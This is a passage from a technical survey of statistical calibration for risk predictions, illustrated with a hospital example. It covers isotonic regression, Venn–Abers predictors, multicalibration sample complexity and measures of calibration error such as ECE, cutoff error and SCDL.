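Isotonic regression determines the bins from the data. It fits the step function that minimises squared error among all functions that never decrease as the model's output rises. Suppose six patients, in increasing order of predicted risk, have the outcomes 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1. The second patient had a complication but the next two did not, so the fit merges these three into a block with a rate of 1/3. The fitted values are 0, 1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 1 and 1.

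The hospital doesn't have to choose B, and the number of blocks grows with the sample. When the true rate changes smoothly with the output, a block typically contains on the order of n^(2/3) patients, which is 100 for n = 1,000, ignoring constants. *Generalized Venn and Venn-Abers Calibration with Applications in Conformal Prediction* (van der Laan and Alaa, 2025) shows that the root-mean-square calibration error shrinks at the rate n^(−1/3) if the cases are i.i.d. and there is a limit on how much the true rate can rise and fall in total as the output increases.

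Rossellini and colleagues prove a finite-sample bound without the second assumption, but for a weaker measure, cutoff calibration error, in which errors in opposite directions can cancel within a range of predictions. With probability at least 1 − η, this error is at most

( 30 + 2√(2 ln(2/η)) ) / √n.

For η = 0.1 and n = 1,000, the formula gives a bound of 1.10, which is useless because the error cannot exceed 1. Reducing the bound to 0.05 would take about 490,000 patients. The result shows that isotonic regression converges at a rate of 1/√n for every distribution, but the constants are too large for the bound to certify a hospital's predictions.

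Isotonic regression can also overfit badly at the extremes. If the patient with the highest output had a complication, that patient's fitted value is always 100%, even if everyone's true risk is 30%. *Large-scale probabilistic prediction with and without validity guarantees* (Vovk, Petej and Fedorova, 2015) cites earlier reports that isotonic regression often produces miscalibrated predictions and overfits more than Platt scaling when data are scarce.

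### Venn–Abers predictors

The Venn–Abers method, which Vovk and Petej (2012) introduced in *Venn-Abers Predictors*, shows how sensitive the isotonic fit is to one more patient. The second half of the name comes from the initials of the five statisticians whose paper introduced the underlying technique. The faster version by Vovk, Petej and Fedorova uses an already trained model and works as follows:

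1. Add the new patient to the calibration set with the outcome 0, fit isotonic regression to all n + 1 patients, and call the new patient's fitted value p₀.
2. Repeat with the outcome 1 to get p₁.
3. Report both values.

Suppose a new patient has a higher output than any of the six in the example. If the outcome is 0, the fit merges this patient with the two who have the next-highest outputs, so p₀ is 2/3. If the outcome is 1, p₁ is 1. Ordinary isotonic regression would give 100%, while the Venn–Abers interval from 67% to 100% shows how little evidence there is. If all 1,000 hospital patients were in one block and 300 had complications, the two values would be 300/1,001 and 301/1,001, or 29.97% and 30.07%.

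One of the two values is perfectly calibrated, for any distribution and sample size. Suppose we fit isotonic regression to all 1,001 patients with their true outcomes, so that each fitted value is the complication rate in its block. If we know the 1,001 records but not which one belongs to the new patient, each is equally likely by exchangeability. If the new patient's fitted value is 30%, the patient is equally likely to be anyone with that value, and 30% of those patients had complications. The hospital doesn't know the new patient's outcome, but it fits the regression once with each possible outcome, so one of the two fits uses the true one.

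The calibrated value is p₁ for patients who will have a complication and p₀ for the rest, so the hospital cannot know in advance which one to use. The guarantee also averages over calibration sets. Angelopoulos and colleagues describe the output as an interval-valued prediction of P(Y = 1 | f(X)), but it is not a confidence interval for that probability, so it can be much narrower than Barber's theorem allows for one. The guarantee can hold even when the interval is uninformative. A method that puts every patient in a separate bin reports 0 and 1 for everyone, and the value that matches the outcome is perfectly calibrated.

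Vovk and Petej also prove a converse: if a method does not depend on the order of the calibration data and its predictions always include a perfectly calibrated value, those predictions must contain the output of a Venn predictor. Venn–Abers is one type of Venn predictor. For each possible outcome for the new patient, a Venn predictor sorts all n + 1 patients into categories and reports the complication rate in the new patient's category.

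Decisions often require a single probability. *Self-Calibrating Conformal Prediction* (van der Laan and Alaa, 2024) takes the midpoint of the interval and moves it towards the overall average in proportion to the interval's width. For the new patient with an interval from 67% to 100%, the midpoint is 83%, the width is a third and the average outcome is 50%, so the result is 72%. A single probability does not keep the exact guarantee, but in experiments by Vovk and colleagues, those from a cross-validated version of the method were consistently more accurate than those from Platt scaling or ordinary isotonic regression.

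### Intervals that are valid given the prediction

The same approach works for numerical outcomes such as a fall in blood pressure. The hospital tries every possible outcome for the new patient and gets a range of recalibrated predictions, one of which equals the mean outcome among patients who receive it. If the outcome has no upper or lower limit, this range is infinite. *Inductive Venn–Abers and related regressors* (Petej and Vovk, 2026) handles such outcomes by adding an element of conformal prediction. In the paper's experiments, single predictions derived from the method were somewhat more accurate than those of standard regression methods when training sets were large.

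Van der Laan and Alaa's self-calibrating conformal prediction adds a prediction interval for the outcome itself. For each candidate outcome y, it does the following:

1. Add the new patient with outcome y and fit isotonic regression to all n + 1 patients.
2. Find the patients whose recalibrated prediction equals the new patient's, and compute the absolute error of each, including the new patient.
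3. Keep y if the new patient's error is no larger than the 90% quantile of these errors.

Coverage is then at least 90% among patients with the same recalibrated prediction, not just on average over everyone. If errors never tie, the average gap between this coverage and 90% is at most the expected number of blocks divided by n + 1, which is about 1 percentage point for ten blocks and 1,000 patients. The guarantee uses the recalibrated prediction calculated with the true outcome, so the hospital knows that prediction only to within the Venn–Abers range, which is narrow in large samples.

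Conditioning on one number is much easier than conditioning on everything in a patient's record. If the spread of outcomes depends mainly on their predicted mean, the intervals will also have roughly the right coverage at individual inputs. Van der Laan and Alaa tested this on survey data on 15,656 people's use of medical services. When they deliberately used a model that overestimated outcomes, their method corrected the bias, while the standard intervals stayed centred on the wrong predictions.

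A 2025 paper recalibrates the width of a prediction interval instead of its centre. A model first predicts the 90% quantile of the absolute error for each case, and the Venn–Abers procedure recalibrates this prediction using isotonic regression with the pinball loss. Coverage is then valid given the interval's width. The paper compares the method with others on six datasets, measuring the average shortfall below 90% coverage among cases with similar predicted errors. On the bicycle-rental data, the shortfall was 1.9 percentage points, compared with 10 for split conformal prediction and 3.1 for conformalised quantile regression. The intervals were also about 30% narrower than those of split conformal prediction. On the other five datasets, the advantage over conformalised quantile regression was at most 0.3 points, and on one of them split conformal prediction had the smallest shortfall.

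## Calibrating probabilities within many groups at once

Recalibration compares predictions with outcomes among all patients who receive the same prediction, whichever group they belong to. In the hospital where 900 patients have a 25% risk and 100 have a 75% risk, a forecast of 30% for everyone passes this check perfectly. The hospital finds the error only if it checks the small group separately. It can check many groups this way, including overlapping ones, and there are two possible requirements it could set for them.

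### Multiaccuracy and multicalibration

A model is multiaccurate if its average prediction in every group G on the list is close to that group's complication rate:

|E[Y − f(X) | X ∈ G]| ≤ α.

It is multicalibrated if the same holds at each predicted value v within each group:

|E[Y − f(X) | X ∈ G, f(X) = v]| ≤ α.

Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, introduced multicalibration and studied multiaccuracy under another name. Their definition of multicalibration exempts a fraction α of each group, because some predicted values are too rare to check.

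Multicalibration implies multiaccuracy, apart from a small loss due to the exemption, because errors that are small at every predicted value are also small on average. The converse is false. Suppose half of the hospital's patients are women, and the model predicts a 20% risk of complications for half of each sex and 40% for the other half. The actual complication rates are as follows.

| | Predicted 20% | Predicted 40% | All |
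|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 10% | 50% | 30% |
| Men | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Everyone | 20% | 40% | 30% |

The average prediction is correctly 30% for both sexes, so the model is multiaccurate. The bottom row shows that it is also perfectly calibrated over the whole population. Yet it is off by 10 percentage points for every patient group and predicted value in the table. Among women, it understates the differences in risk, and among men it predicts differences that don't exist.

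Hébert-Johnson and colleagues, who were concerned with fairness, describe a bank that gives every member of a poor community the same low probability of repaying a loan. If the probability matches the community's average, the bank's predictions are calibrated there, but creditworthy members can't get loans. Adding those members to the list as a separate group would protect them, if the bank's data can identify them. The researchers therefore suggest including every sufficiently large group that a simple rule can pick out, such as any combination of four attributes. With 20 yes-or-no symptoms, there are 77,520 such combinations. Listing all conceivable groups would be too demanding, because the model would then need every patient's true risk.

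### Correcting one group at a time

The original algorithm repeatedly looks for a group and a prediction level where the model is wrong, and corrects the predictions there:

1. Start from any predictions, such as 50% for everyone, and divide the range from 0 to 1 into intervals.
2. For each group and interval, take the group's members whose predictions lie in that interval. Skip this cell if it is very small.
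3. If the cell's complication rate differs from its average prediction by more than the tolerance, add the difference to the prediction of everyone in the cell. Cut off the results at 0 and 1.
4. When no cell needs correcting, replace the predictions in each interval by their average.

Suppose the hospital starts by forecasting a 30% risk for everyone, and its list of groups contains the small group and the whole population. The complication rate in the small group is 75%, so the first correction adds 45 points to the predictions for its 100 members. The forecast is then no longer calibrated over the whole population, because the 900 patients whose prediction is still 30% have a complication rate of 25%. The second correction subtracts 5 points from their predictions. The forecast is then calibrated in both groups, and the algorithm stops.

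With more groups, corrections could conceivably go on undoing one another forever. The proof that they don't uses the mean squared error. If a cell contains a fraction q of the population and its complication rate exceeds its average prediction by b, adding b to its predictions reduces the squared error within the cell by

E[(Y − f(X))²] − E[(Y − f(X) − b)²] = 2b · b − b² = b²,

and therefore reduces the error over the whole population by qb². Cutting off predictions at 0 and 1 can only reduce it further. In the example, the first correction lowers the error by 0.1 × 0.45² = 0.02025 and the second by 0.9 × 0.05² = 0.00225, which takes it from 0.2100 to 0.1875.

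The squared error can't fall below zero, so the number of corrections is limited. Suppose the tolerance is 10 percentage points and the hospital skips cells with less than 0.1% of the population. Each correction then lowers the error by at least 0.1² × 0.001 = 0.00001. If the hospital starts by predicting 50% for everyone, the error starts at 0.25, so there can be at most 25,000 corrections, however many groups are on the list.

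The argument also shows that multicalibration need not make predictions less accurate. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that, for any model, there is a multicalibrated one whose mean squared error is higher by less than 6α, and that large changes to the predictions improve them.

### Using the same patients for every correction

The hospital has to estimate the complication rate in each cell from its records. It chooses which cells to examine based on earlier corrections, which depended on the same patients, so the usual error bounds for cells chosen in advance don't apply. Drawing new patients for every correction would make those bounds apply, but it would require far too many patients.

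Hébert-Johnson and colleagues instead limit what the algorithm can learn from the sample. It submits a cell's average prediction and receives either the answer "close enough" or a noisy estimate of the complication rate. The noise satisfies differential privacy, which means that no single patient's record has much influence on the answers. This also prevents the corrections from fitting accidental features of the sample. If every group makes up at least a fraction γ of the population and the list 𝒢 contains |𝒢| groups, the number of patients required is of order

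log|𝒢| / (α^(11/2) γ^(3/2)).

At α = γ = 0.1, this is ten million patients, before constants and the logarithm.

Computing time can also be an obstacle, because the algorithm may have to search the whole list of groups for each correction. Searching 77,520 groups is feasible, but richer classes can contain far too many. A faster search is possible if there is an efficient way to find a rule that is at least slightly correlated with the model's errors whenever some group on the list is strongly correlated with them. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that multicalibration is essentially as hard as finding such a rule. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, the computing time for some classes must grow as some power of the number of groups.

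### From ε⁻² to ε⁻³ patients

Later work asks how many patients any method would need. To compare methods, researchers mostly use a version of the expected calibration error (ECE):

max over G of Σ_v |E[1{X ∈ G, f(X) = v} · (v − Y)]|.

For each group, this adds up the errors at all predicted values, weighting each by the fraction of the whole population that is in the group and receives that prediction. In the example with men and women, the total is 0.25 × 10 + 0.25 × 10 = 5 points for each sex. This weighting permits larger errors in smaller groups. A limit of 1 point allows a gap of 10 points in a group with a tenth of the population, and any gap in a group with less than 1%.

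Plain calibration to an ECE of ε takes about ε⁻² patients, because the hospital can predict the observed complication rate for everyone, and the error of that single prediction shrinks like 1/√n.

A similar approach works for a small, fixed list of groups. Three groups divide the population into at most 2³ = 8 cells, according to which of the groups a patient belongs to. For each patient, the hospital can predict the rate observed in that patient's cell. Ignoring constants, this takes up to 2^|𝒢| · ε⁻² patients. For a fixed list the requirement still grows like ε⁻², but each additional group can double it. At ε = 0.01, the hospital needs up to 80,000 patients for three groups and up to 1.28 million for seven.

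A better method exists for longer lists of groups. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) proves that about ε⁻³ patients are necessary and sufficient, up to logarithmic factors, when the number of groups may grow like any fixed power of 1/ε. At ε = 0.01, plain calibration needs 10⁴ patients and multicalibration needs 10⁶, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

The exponent 3 comes from a trade-off in how many different predictions to allow. Rounding the model's predictions to K evenly spaced values adds an error of order 1/K, and sampling error is of order √(K/n), much as with K bins in recalibration. The total is smallest when K is about n^(1/3), which gives an error of about n^(−1/3). Plain calibration avoids this trade-off by using a single value, but that is not enough for a demanding list of groups.

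The number of groups has little effect on the number of patients required. *Optimal Deterministic Multicalibration and Omniprediction* (Noarov and Roth, 2026) gives a bound of order (1/ε + log|𝒢|)/ε² patients, up to logarithmic factors. At ε = 0.01, a million groups add about 14 to the sum in brackets, while 1/ε adds 100.

For the hospital's 1,000 patients, the ε⁻³ requirement gives an error of about 10 points. Because errors are weighted by group size, this would allow an error of 100 points in the subgroup with a tenth of the population, so the general rate guarantees nothing there. If the hospital cares only about this subgroup, it can use the subgroup's 100 calibration patients to estimate a rate of 75% with a standard error of 4.3 points. The ε⁻³ requirement describes the worst case for a carefully chosen list of groups.

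### Why the hard case requires individual risks

To prove that fewer patients aren't enough, the April 2026 paper constructs a population in which a multicalibrated model must predict nearly every individual risk accurately. There are m equally common types of patient, where m is about 1/ε divided by a logarithm. The types come in pairs, and each pair has a higher base risk than the one before. With 16 types, for example, the base risk could be 25% for types 1 and 2, 26.6% for types 3 and 4, 28.1% for types 5 and 6, and so on. The odd-numbered type in each pair has the base risk. The even-numbered type has either the base risk or 0.4 percentage points more, and the hospital doesn't know which.

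When patients share a predicted risk v, that prediction is too high for types up to some cutoff and too low for types beyond it, because true risk never falls as the type number rises. Under plain calibration, these errors can cancel. But if the types up to the cutoff formed a group on the list, the overestimates and underestimates would be in separate groups, and both would show up in the multicalibration error.

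Each predicted value has its own cutoff, but the multicalibration error is calculated for one group at a time. The paper therefore constructs a list of groups, and the list's length grows only like the fourth power of log(1/ε). Weighted combinations of these groups approximate every possible cutoff, with weights that sum to at most a multiple of log m. It follows that the average absolute error in individual risks is at most 6(1 + log₂ m) times the multicalibration error.

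If the multicalibration error is small enough, the prediction errors are therefore much smaller than the height of the hidden steps. Any two step patterns in the construction differ in at least an eighth of the pairs, so predictions this accurate identify the whole pattern. Detecting a difference in risk of order 1/m takes about m² patients of a given type. With m types, the total is about m³, or ε⁻³ ignoring logarithmic factors. For ε = 0.01, this means roughly 100 types with 10,000 patients each.

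This is consistent with the result that individual risks are impossible to determine when inputs never repeat, because here every input appears thousands of times. The lower bound also doesn't apply to every list of groups, since a list that lets the model pool patients with different risks can require much less data.

### Calibrating the mean, variance and skewness together

A hospital planning its beds may want to predict the average length of stay for patients like the one being admitted, how much stays vary, and whether a few are extremely long. *Sample Complexity of Multicalibration for Multilevel Properties* (Lu, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2026) studies lists of k such properties, where each property's definition may depend on the earlier ones. For example, variance is defined using the mean, and skewness, a measure of asymmetry, is defined using both the mean and the variance.

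Calibrating the variance on its own can be impossible. Suppose half of a hospital's patients always stay one day and the other half always stay two. The variance is zero within each half, so calibration in both groups requires predicting zero for everyone. But the variance among all patients who receive that prediction is 0.25, so the forecast isn't calibrated for the whole population. The conflict disappears if the hospital also predicts the mean and checks the variance only among patients with the same pair of predictions.

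This requires a much larger sample. For k properties, it takes about ε^−(k + 2) patients, up to logarithmic factors, when the number of groups grows no faster than a power of 1/ε. The lower bound extends the staircase to a grid with about 1/ε steps in each of k directions. The grid has about ε^(−k) types of patient, and each type still requires about ε⁻² patients. At ε = 0.01, the mean and variance together would require about 10⁸ patients, and adding skewness raises this to about 10¹⁰. Lu and colleagues prove their bounds under regularity conditions on the properties, so these bounds, unlike those for the mean alone, don't hold for every distribution.

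### Predictions that involve chance

Many of the methods with the best rates are randomised. They process the calibration patients one at a time, revise the prediction rule after each, and pick one of these rules at random for each new patient. Two patients with identical records can therefore receive different predictions, which Noarov and Roth consider awkward for a notion meant to make predictions trustworthy. Randomisation also makes the predictions harder to audit or reproduce.

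Until June 2026, methods with fixed predictions needed far more patients. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* and Noarov and Roth convert some earlier guarantees to ECE, and the table gives the resulting sample sizes.

| Year of the method | Predictions | Patients needed | At ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Fixed | ε⁻⁷ | 10¹⁴ |
| 2022 | Randomised | ε⁻⁴ | 10⁸ |
| 2023 | Fixed | ε⁻⁶ | 10¹² |
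| 2025 | Randomised | ε⁻³ | 10⁶ |
| 2026 | Fixed | ε⁻³ | 10⁶ |

Some of the older methods look worse here than they would under the error measures their designers used. The 2017 entry is the bound of Hébert-Johnson and colleagues with both α and γ set to about ε, since ECE has no minimum group size.

Noarov and Roth show that a randomized model can lose its calibration if we draw one prediction for each input and keep it, even without groups. Suppose there are two equally common types of patient. Type A never has complications and type B always does. For type A, the model predicts 1/3 with probability 2/3 and 2/3 with probability 1/3. For type B, these probabilities are swapped. Among patients with a prediction of 1/3, two thirds are of type A and one third are of type B, so the complication rate is exactly 1/3. The prediction of 2/3 is also calibrated. But if each type has a fixed prediction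 of 1/3 or 2/3, the ECE is at least 1/6.

If every input is rare, fixing the draws does no harm, because the errors average out over many inputs. If an input is very common, the hospital can estimate its risk accurately. Inputs with frequencies between roughly ε³ and ε are difficult because they are too common for the errors to average out but too rare for an accurate estimate. To handle them, Noarov and Roth compute a confidence interval for the risk at each input that repeats in the data, and allow random predictions only in or near that interval. The more common an input is, the narrower its interval and the less it matters which prediction the method draws, so they can reach ε⁻³ with fixed predictions.

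Randomisation does help with a weaker requirement called calibrated multiaccuracy, which combines multiaccuracy with plain calibration over the whole population. The model in the table of men and women satisfies it. Researchers have shown that it can replace multicalibration in some applications, such as making one set of predictions that serves many decisions with different costs. Lu, Noarov and Roth (2026), in *Calibrated Multiaccuracy*, prove that randomised predictions need about

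log|𝒢|/ε² + ε^(−5/2)

patients, while fixed ones need about

log|𝒢|/ε² + (log|𝒢|)^(1/3) · ε^(−8/3).

With 100 groups and ε = 0.01, the two formulas give about 146,000 and 404,000 patients, ignoring constants, compared with about a million for multicalibration. All three rates are the same when log|𝒢| reaches about 1/ε.

The randomised method needs fewer patients because it rounds predictions without changing each group's average prediction. For example, it rounds a prediction of 23% to 20% with probability 0.7 and to 30% with probability 0.3. The method also spaces the permitted values so that the calibration errors from rounding to neighbouring values nearly cancel. With K values, this reduces the calibration error from rounding from 1/K to 1/K². Balancing 1/K² against the sampling error √(K/n) gives a total error of n^(−2/5), so reaching an error of ε requires ε^(−5/2) patients.

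### When an adversary chooses the cases

All these results assume that the patients are i.i.d. In the online version, patients arrive one at a time and the hospital must make each prediction before it sees the outcome. An adversary who knows the method and all its past predictions chooses the next patient and outcome. Any guarantee then holds for every sequence of patients, without assuming even exchangeability.

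Fixed predictions can't be calibrated in this setting. The adversary can cause a complication whenever the predicted risk is below 50% and prevent one otherwise, so every prediction is off by at least 50 points. The hospital therefore has to draw its prediction at random after the adversary has committed to an outcome.

Even with randomisation, plain calibration is harder than for i.i.d. patients. Predicting the base rate no longer works because the adversary can keep changing it. Researchers have proved that no method can achieve an average error of order T^(−1/2) over T patients, and the best known methods have an average error slightly below T^(−1/3).

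*Optimal Lower Bounds for Online Multicalibration* (2026) proves that no algorithm can guarantee a total multicalibration error below T^(2/3), apart from logarithmic factors, and existing algorithms achieve this rate. An average error of 1 point therefore requires about a million patients, the same as in the i.i.d. case. An adversary makes plain calibration harder but doesn't change the exponent for multicalibration.

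Three non-overlapping groups are enough for this lower bound if membership may depend on the prediction as well as the patient's record. If membership may depend only on the record, the proof uses a number of groups that grows like log³T. But with i.i.d. patients, the requirement stays at order ε⁻² for three non-overlapping groups defined by the record.

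## Measuring how miscalibrated a forecast is

The usual measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error (ECE):

ECE = E| E[Y | f(X)] − f(X) |.

If a model outputs only a few different values, the hospital can compare each value with the outcomes of the patients who received it. If the outputs are continuous, few patients share the same prediction, so the hospital has to group patients with similar predictions.

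### Estimating ECE with bins

The standard estimate sorts the test patients into bins by predicted risk and computes

Σ_b (N_b/n) · |ȳ_b − f̄_b|,

where bin b holds N_b of the n patients, ȳ_b is the proportion of them who had the complication and f̄_b is their average prediction. According to *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), this is still the measure that publications usually report. Its value depends heavily on the number of bins.

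Suppose every patient has a 30% risk. A good model predicts very close to 30% for every patient, so its ECE is nearly zero. A bad model predicts very close to 20% for half the patients and very close to 40% for the other half, so its ECE is 10 points. No two predictions are exactly equal. The table shows the average ECE estimate from 1,000 test patients in bins of equal size.

| Bins | Patients per bin | Good model (ECE 0) | Bad model (ECE 10 points) |
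|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1.2 points | 1.2 points |
| 2 | 500 | 1.6 points | 10.0 points |
| 10 | 100 | 3.6 points | 10.0 points |
| 100 | 10 | 11.2 points | 13.9 points |
| 1,000 | 1 | 42 points | 42 points |

In a single bin, the bad model's overestimates and underestimates cancel. With 100 bins, each bin's observed frequency depends on only ten patients, so chance alone creates large gaps between forecasts and frequencies. With one patient per bin, every frequency is 0 or 1 and the two models look equally bad.

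Chatterjee and Barber (2026), in *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*, study the squared version of ECE, which averages the squares of the gaps. They show that sampling noise shifts the binned estimate by at most K/n on average, where K is the number of bins. For a calibrated model with evenly spread predictions, the upward shift is about K/(6n). Earlier researchers had proposed about n^(1/3) bins as a compromise, or ten bins for 1,000 patients. *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) instead adds bins as long as the outcome frequency keeps rising from each bin to the next. *V-ECE* (2026) replaces the bins with a learned recalibration function. That function can get the size of the error wrong without biasing the estimate, as long as it lies on the correct side of each prediction.

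None of these methods works for every model. In an example adapted from Chatterjee and Barber, predictions are spread evenly between 20% and 80%. The true rate alternates between 20 points above the prediction and 20 points below it, switching every 1.2 points along that range. The ECE is 20 points, but an estimate using ten equal bins gives 4 points, even with unlimited data.

### Why ECE has no useful upper bound

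As in the argument about one-to-one recalibration, suppose coin tosses decided the outcome at each output in advance, but with a 30% chance of a complication. The good model's ECE is then 42 points, because its predictions are 30 points off for 70% of patients and 70 points off for the other 30%.

If no output repeats, the records look the same as when everyone has a 30% risk. An upper bound on the ECE that holds with 95% probability for every distribution must therefore be at least 42 points on at least 95% of samples from the original population, however many patients they include. The ECE in that population is practically zero.

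Estimates have the same problem. Chatterjee and Barber show that if the model's outputs fill an interval around c, then for any estimator there is a distribution for which the estimator's average differs from the squared ECE by at least c(1 − c)/2. At c = 50% this is 0.125, halfway between the squared ECE of a calibrated population (0) and that of a coin-toss population (0.25).

The hospital can still put a lower bound on a continuous model's ECE. In the whole population, binning can lower the ECE by letting errors cancel, but it can't raise it. The hospital can therefore show that the model's ECE is large, but not that it is small.

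*Measuring Uncertainty Calibration* (Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues, 2025) derives upper bounds on the ECE in two ways. The first assumes a limit on how much the true rate rises and falls in total as the output increases. This total is at most 1 if a higher output never means a lower risk. The second adds a small random amount of typical size h to every prediction the model issues. Each new value then mixes patients whose original outputs differed slightly, so the true rate changes gradually, with a slope of at most 1/(2h). With h = 1/64, the models tested ranked cases almost as well as before. Even so, bounding the ECE to within about 2 points took around ten million cases. Rounding the model's outputs to a few values, as histogram binning does, needs far fewer cases because the ECE can then be estimated directly.

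### Testable and actionable measures

Rossellini and colleagues argue that a calibration measure should be both testable and actionable. A measure is testable if finite data are enough to estimate it reliably for any distribution, and actionable if a small value guarantees that people who rely on the forecasts make good decisions.

A forecast f(X) of a patient's risk of a complication can guide a choice between two actions, such as treating the patient or not. Suppose the loss is τ for treating someone who would not have had the complication, and 1 − τ for failing to treat someone who does have it. Treating is then best whenever the true risk is at least τ, so a doctor who trusts the model treats whenever f(X) ≥ τ. ECE is actionable because no other way of using the same forecasts can reduce the doctor's average loss by more than the ECE. However, ECE isn't testable when the model's outputs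 are continuous.

ECE can also jump when the predictions barely move. Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues proposed a more stable measure in *A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration* (2022). The distance from calibration, dCE, is the average change needed to turn the model into some perfectly calibrated forecast g:

dCE = smallest value of E|f(X) − g(X)| over all calibrated g.

The other measures are all worst-case weighted averages of the prediction errors,

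E[ w(f(X)) · (Y − f(X)) ],

and they differ in which weights w they allow:

- ECE allows any weights between −1 and 1. The worst case is +1 wherever predictions are too low and −1 wherever they are too high, so nothing cancels.
- Smooth calibration error allows weights between −1 and 1 that change by no more than the prediction does, so nearby predictions get similar weights.
- Cutoff calibration error gives weight 1 to predictions in some interval and 0 to the rest, and takes the largest absolute value over all intervals.

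The measures satisfy

dCE²/9 ≤ cutoff error ≤ ECE,

dCE²/8 ≤ smooth error ≤ 2 · dCE,

and dCE is never larger than ECE. Cutoff error can be far below ECE. In the example with alternating errors, the errors in neighbouring bands cancel, so the worst interval is a single band. It contains 2% of patients with an error of 20 points, which makes the cutoff error 0.4 points.

Rossellini and colleagues describe dCE as testable, with an error that shrinks like 1/√n. But Qiao (2026) later proved, in *Computational and Statistical Hardness of Calibration Distance*, that estimating dCE to within ε takes at least about √M/ε cases, where M is the number of possible inputs. Twenty yes-or-no symptoms have about a million combinations, so for ε = 0.05 the minimum is about 20,000 patients, ignoring constants. Estimation is this hard because the nearest calibrated forecast may depend on the patient's whole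 record. About 1/ε³ cases are enough to avoid overestimating dCE by more than ε, but the estimate may still be too low. A variant called the lower distance uses only predictions and outcomes. It is within a factor of two of the smooth error, which takes about 1/ε² cases to estimate.

### A forecast close to 75% that leads to bad decisions

Rossellini and colleagues show with a small example that dCE is not actionable. Suppose 750 of 1,000 patients will have the complication, and the model predicts 75% − ε for them and 75% + ε for the other 250. Changing every prediction by ε gives a constant forecast of 75%, which is perfectly calibrated, so dCE is at most ε. But everyone with the lower prediction has the complication and nobody with the higher one does, so the ECE is

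0.75 × (0.25 + ε) + 0.25 × (0.75 + ε) = 3/8 + ε.

A doctor with a threshold of 75% treats exactly the 250 patients who don't need it. The average loss is 0.25 × 0.75 + 0.75 × 0.25 = 3/8. With the constant forecast, the doctor would treat everyone and lose half as much. Treating only the patients with the lower prediction would avoid all losses.

For ε = 1 point, dCE is at most 1 point. The smooth error is 0.9 points because its weights can hardly differ between 74% and 76%. The cutoff error is 19.5 points because the interval below 75% contains three quarters of the patients, each with an error of 26 points. The ECE is 38.5 points.

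### What cutoff error guarantees

When the cutoff error is small, doctors who treat whenever f(X) ≥ τ could do only slightly better with another monotone rule, meaning one that switches between treating and not treating at most once as the predicted risk rises. Rossellini and colleagues prove that the best monotone rule would reduce the doctors' loss by at most twice the cutoff error. They consider the restriction to monotone rules reasonable, since nobody would carry an umbrella only when the forecast chance of rain is between 20% and 50%.

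In the example with alternating errors, no monotone rule can reduce the average loss by more than 0.008 at a threshold of 50%. A rule that chose correctly in every narrow band would reduce it by 0.033, but the hospital would first have to find the bands.

To estimate the cutoff error, the hospital can sort its patients by predicted risk and keep a running total of Y − f(X). The estimate is the difference between the highest and lowest values of this total, including its starting value of zero, divided by n. With probability at least 1 − η, it is within

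( 20 + √(2 ln(1/η)) ) / √n

of the true cutoff error for any distribution. The rate of 1/√n is as fast as for a simple average, but at n = 1,000 and η = 0.05 the bound is 71 points.

Most of that bound allows for estimates that are too high. A hospital that only needs an upper limit can drop the 20, because sampling noise raises the estimate on average. The true cutoff error then exceeds the estimate by more than √(2 ln(1/η)/n) with probability at most η. For 1,000 patients and 95% confidence, this margin is 7.7 points. The good model with predictions near 30% would typically have an estimated error of about 2.3 points by chance, so the hospital could certify a true cutoff error of about 10 points or less.

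### Protection against every remapping

*Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues, May 2026) drops the restriction to monotone rules. It considers decisions with any number of possible actions and utilities between 0 and 1. Swap regret is the average utility a decision-maker could have gained by consistently replacing some actions with others.

No measure can both bound swap regret for people who act on the exact predictions and approach zero on samples from a calibrated forecast. If every prediction is different, a rule chosen in hindsight can match each one to its outcome. In one example, the apparent regret is at least 1/9 however large the sample, even though the predictions are calibrated and lie between 1/3 and 2/3.

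Their solution is to have users round the predictions before acting. The new measure, soft-binned calibration decision loss (SCDL), works as follows:

1. Choose a grid with spacing 1/m, and randomly round each prediction up or down to a grid value so that its expected value stays the same.
2. For each pair of neighbouring grid values, consider decisions whose threshold lies between them. Calculate the average amount by which true rates fall on the wrong side of both values.
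3. Take the largest of these averages, or 1/m if that is larger.
4. Repeat for m = 2, 4, 8 and so on, and report the smallest result.

If the SCDL is α and users round to the matching grid, their swap regret is at most 4α for every such decision. The table compares this measure with earlier ones. The last column ignores constants and logarithms.

| Measure | Alternatives it protects against | Estimation error | Cases for an error of 0.01 |
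|---|---|---|---|
| Cutoff error | Monotone rules | n^(−1/2) | 10⁴ |
| Square root of smooth error | All, if users adjust how they respond | n^(−1/4) | 10⁸ |
| Binned ECE, n^(1/3) bins | All, if users round | n^(−1/3) | 10⁶ |
| SCDL | All, if users round | n^(−1/2) | 10⁴ |

No measure with this full protection can have an error that shrinks faster than n^(−1/2), so SCDL is optimal up to logarithmic factors. But these factors are large enough that, even for calibrated forecasts, the proven rate of (ln n)/√n falls below n^(−1/3) only after about 24 million cases, ignoring constants.

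In simulations with 1,000 cases, SCDL did better than this comparison suggests. For a nearly correct model, its average was 0.016 and its standard deviation was 0.003, compared with 0.043 and 0.011 for binned ECE. This stability probably comes partly from the definition, since SCDL often equals exactly 1/m, and 1/64 is about 0.016. When Bairaktari and colleagues replaced each prediction f with 1 − f, cutoff error no longer tracked the regret, but SCDL was still moderately correlated with it.

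The restriction to monotone rules matters less when there are few actions. Roth and Shi showed that swap regret is at most a constant times the number of actions times the cutoff error. A doctor who either treats or doesn't has only two actions, so a small cutoff error is enough to keep swap regret small.

### Comparing patients with neighbouring predictions

Chatterjee and Barber's measure, published in September 2026, needs no bins. It sorts the patients by predicted risk and averages the products of neighbouring errors:

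(1/n) Σ (Y_i − f_i)(Y_{i+1} − f_{i+1}).

If two patients have the same prediction, their outcomes vary independently, so the product of their errors averages to the squared calibration gap. Neighbours in the sorted list have almost the same prediction, so the measure approximates the squared ECE.

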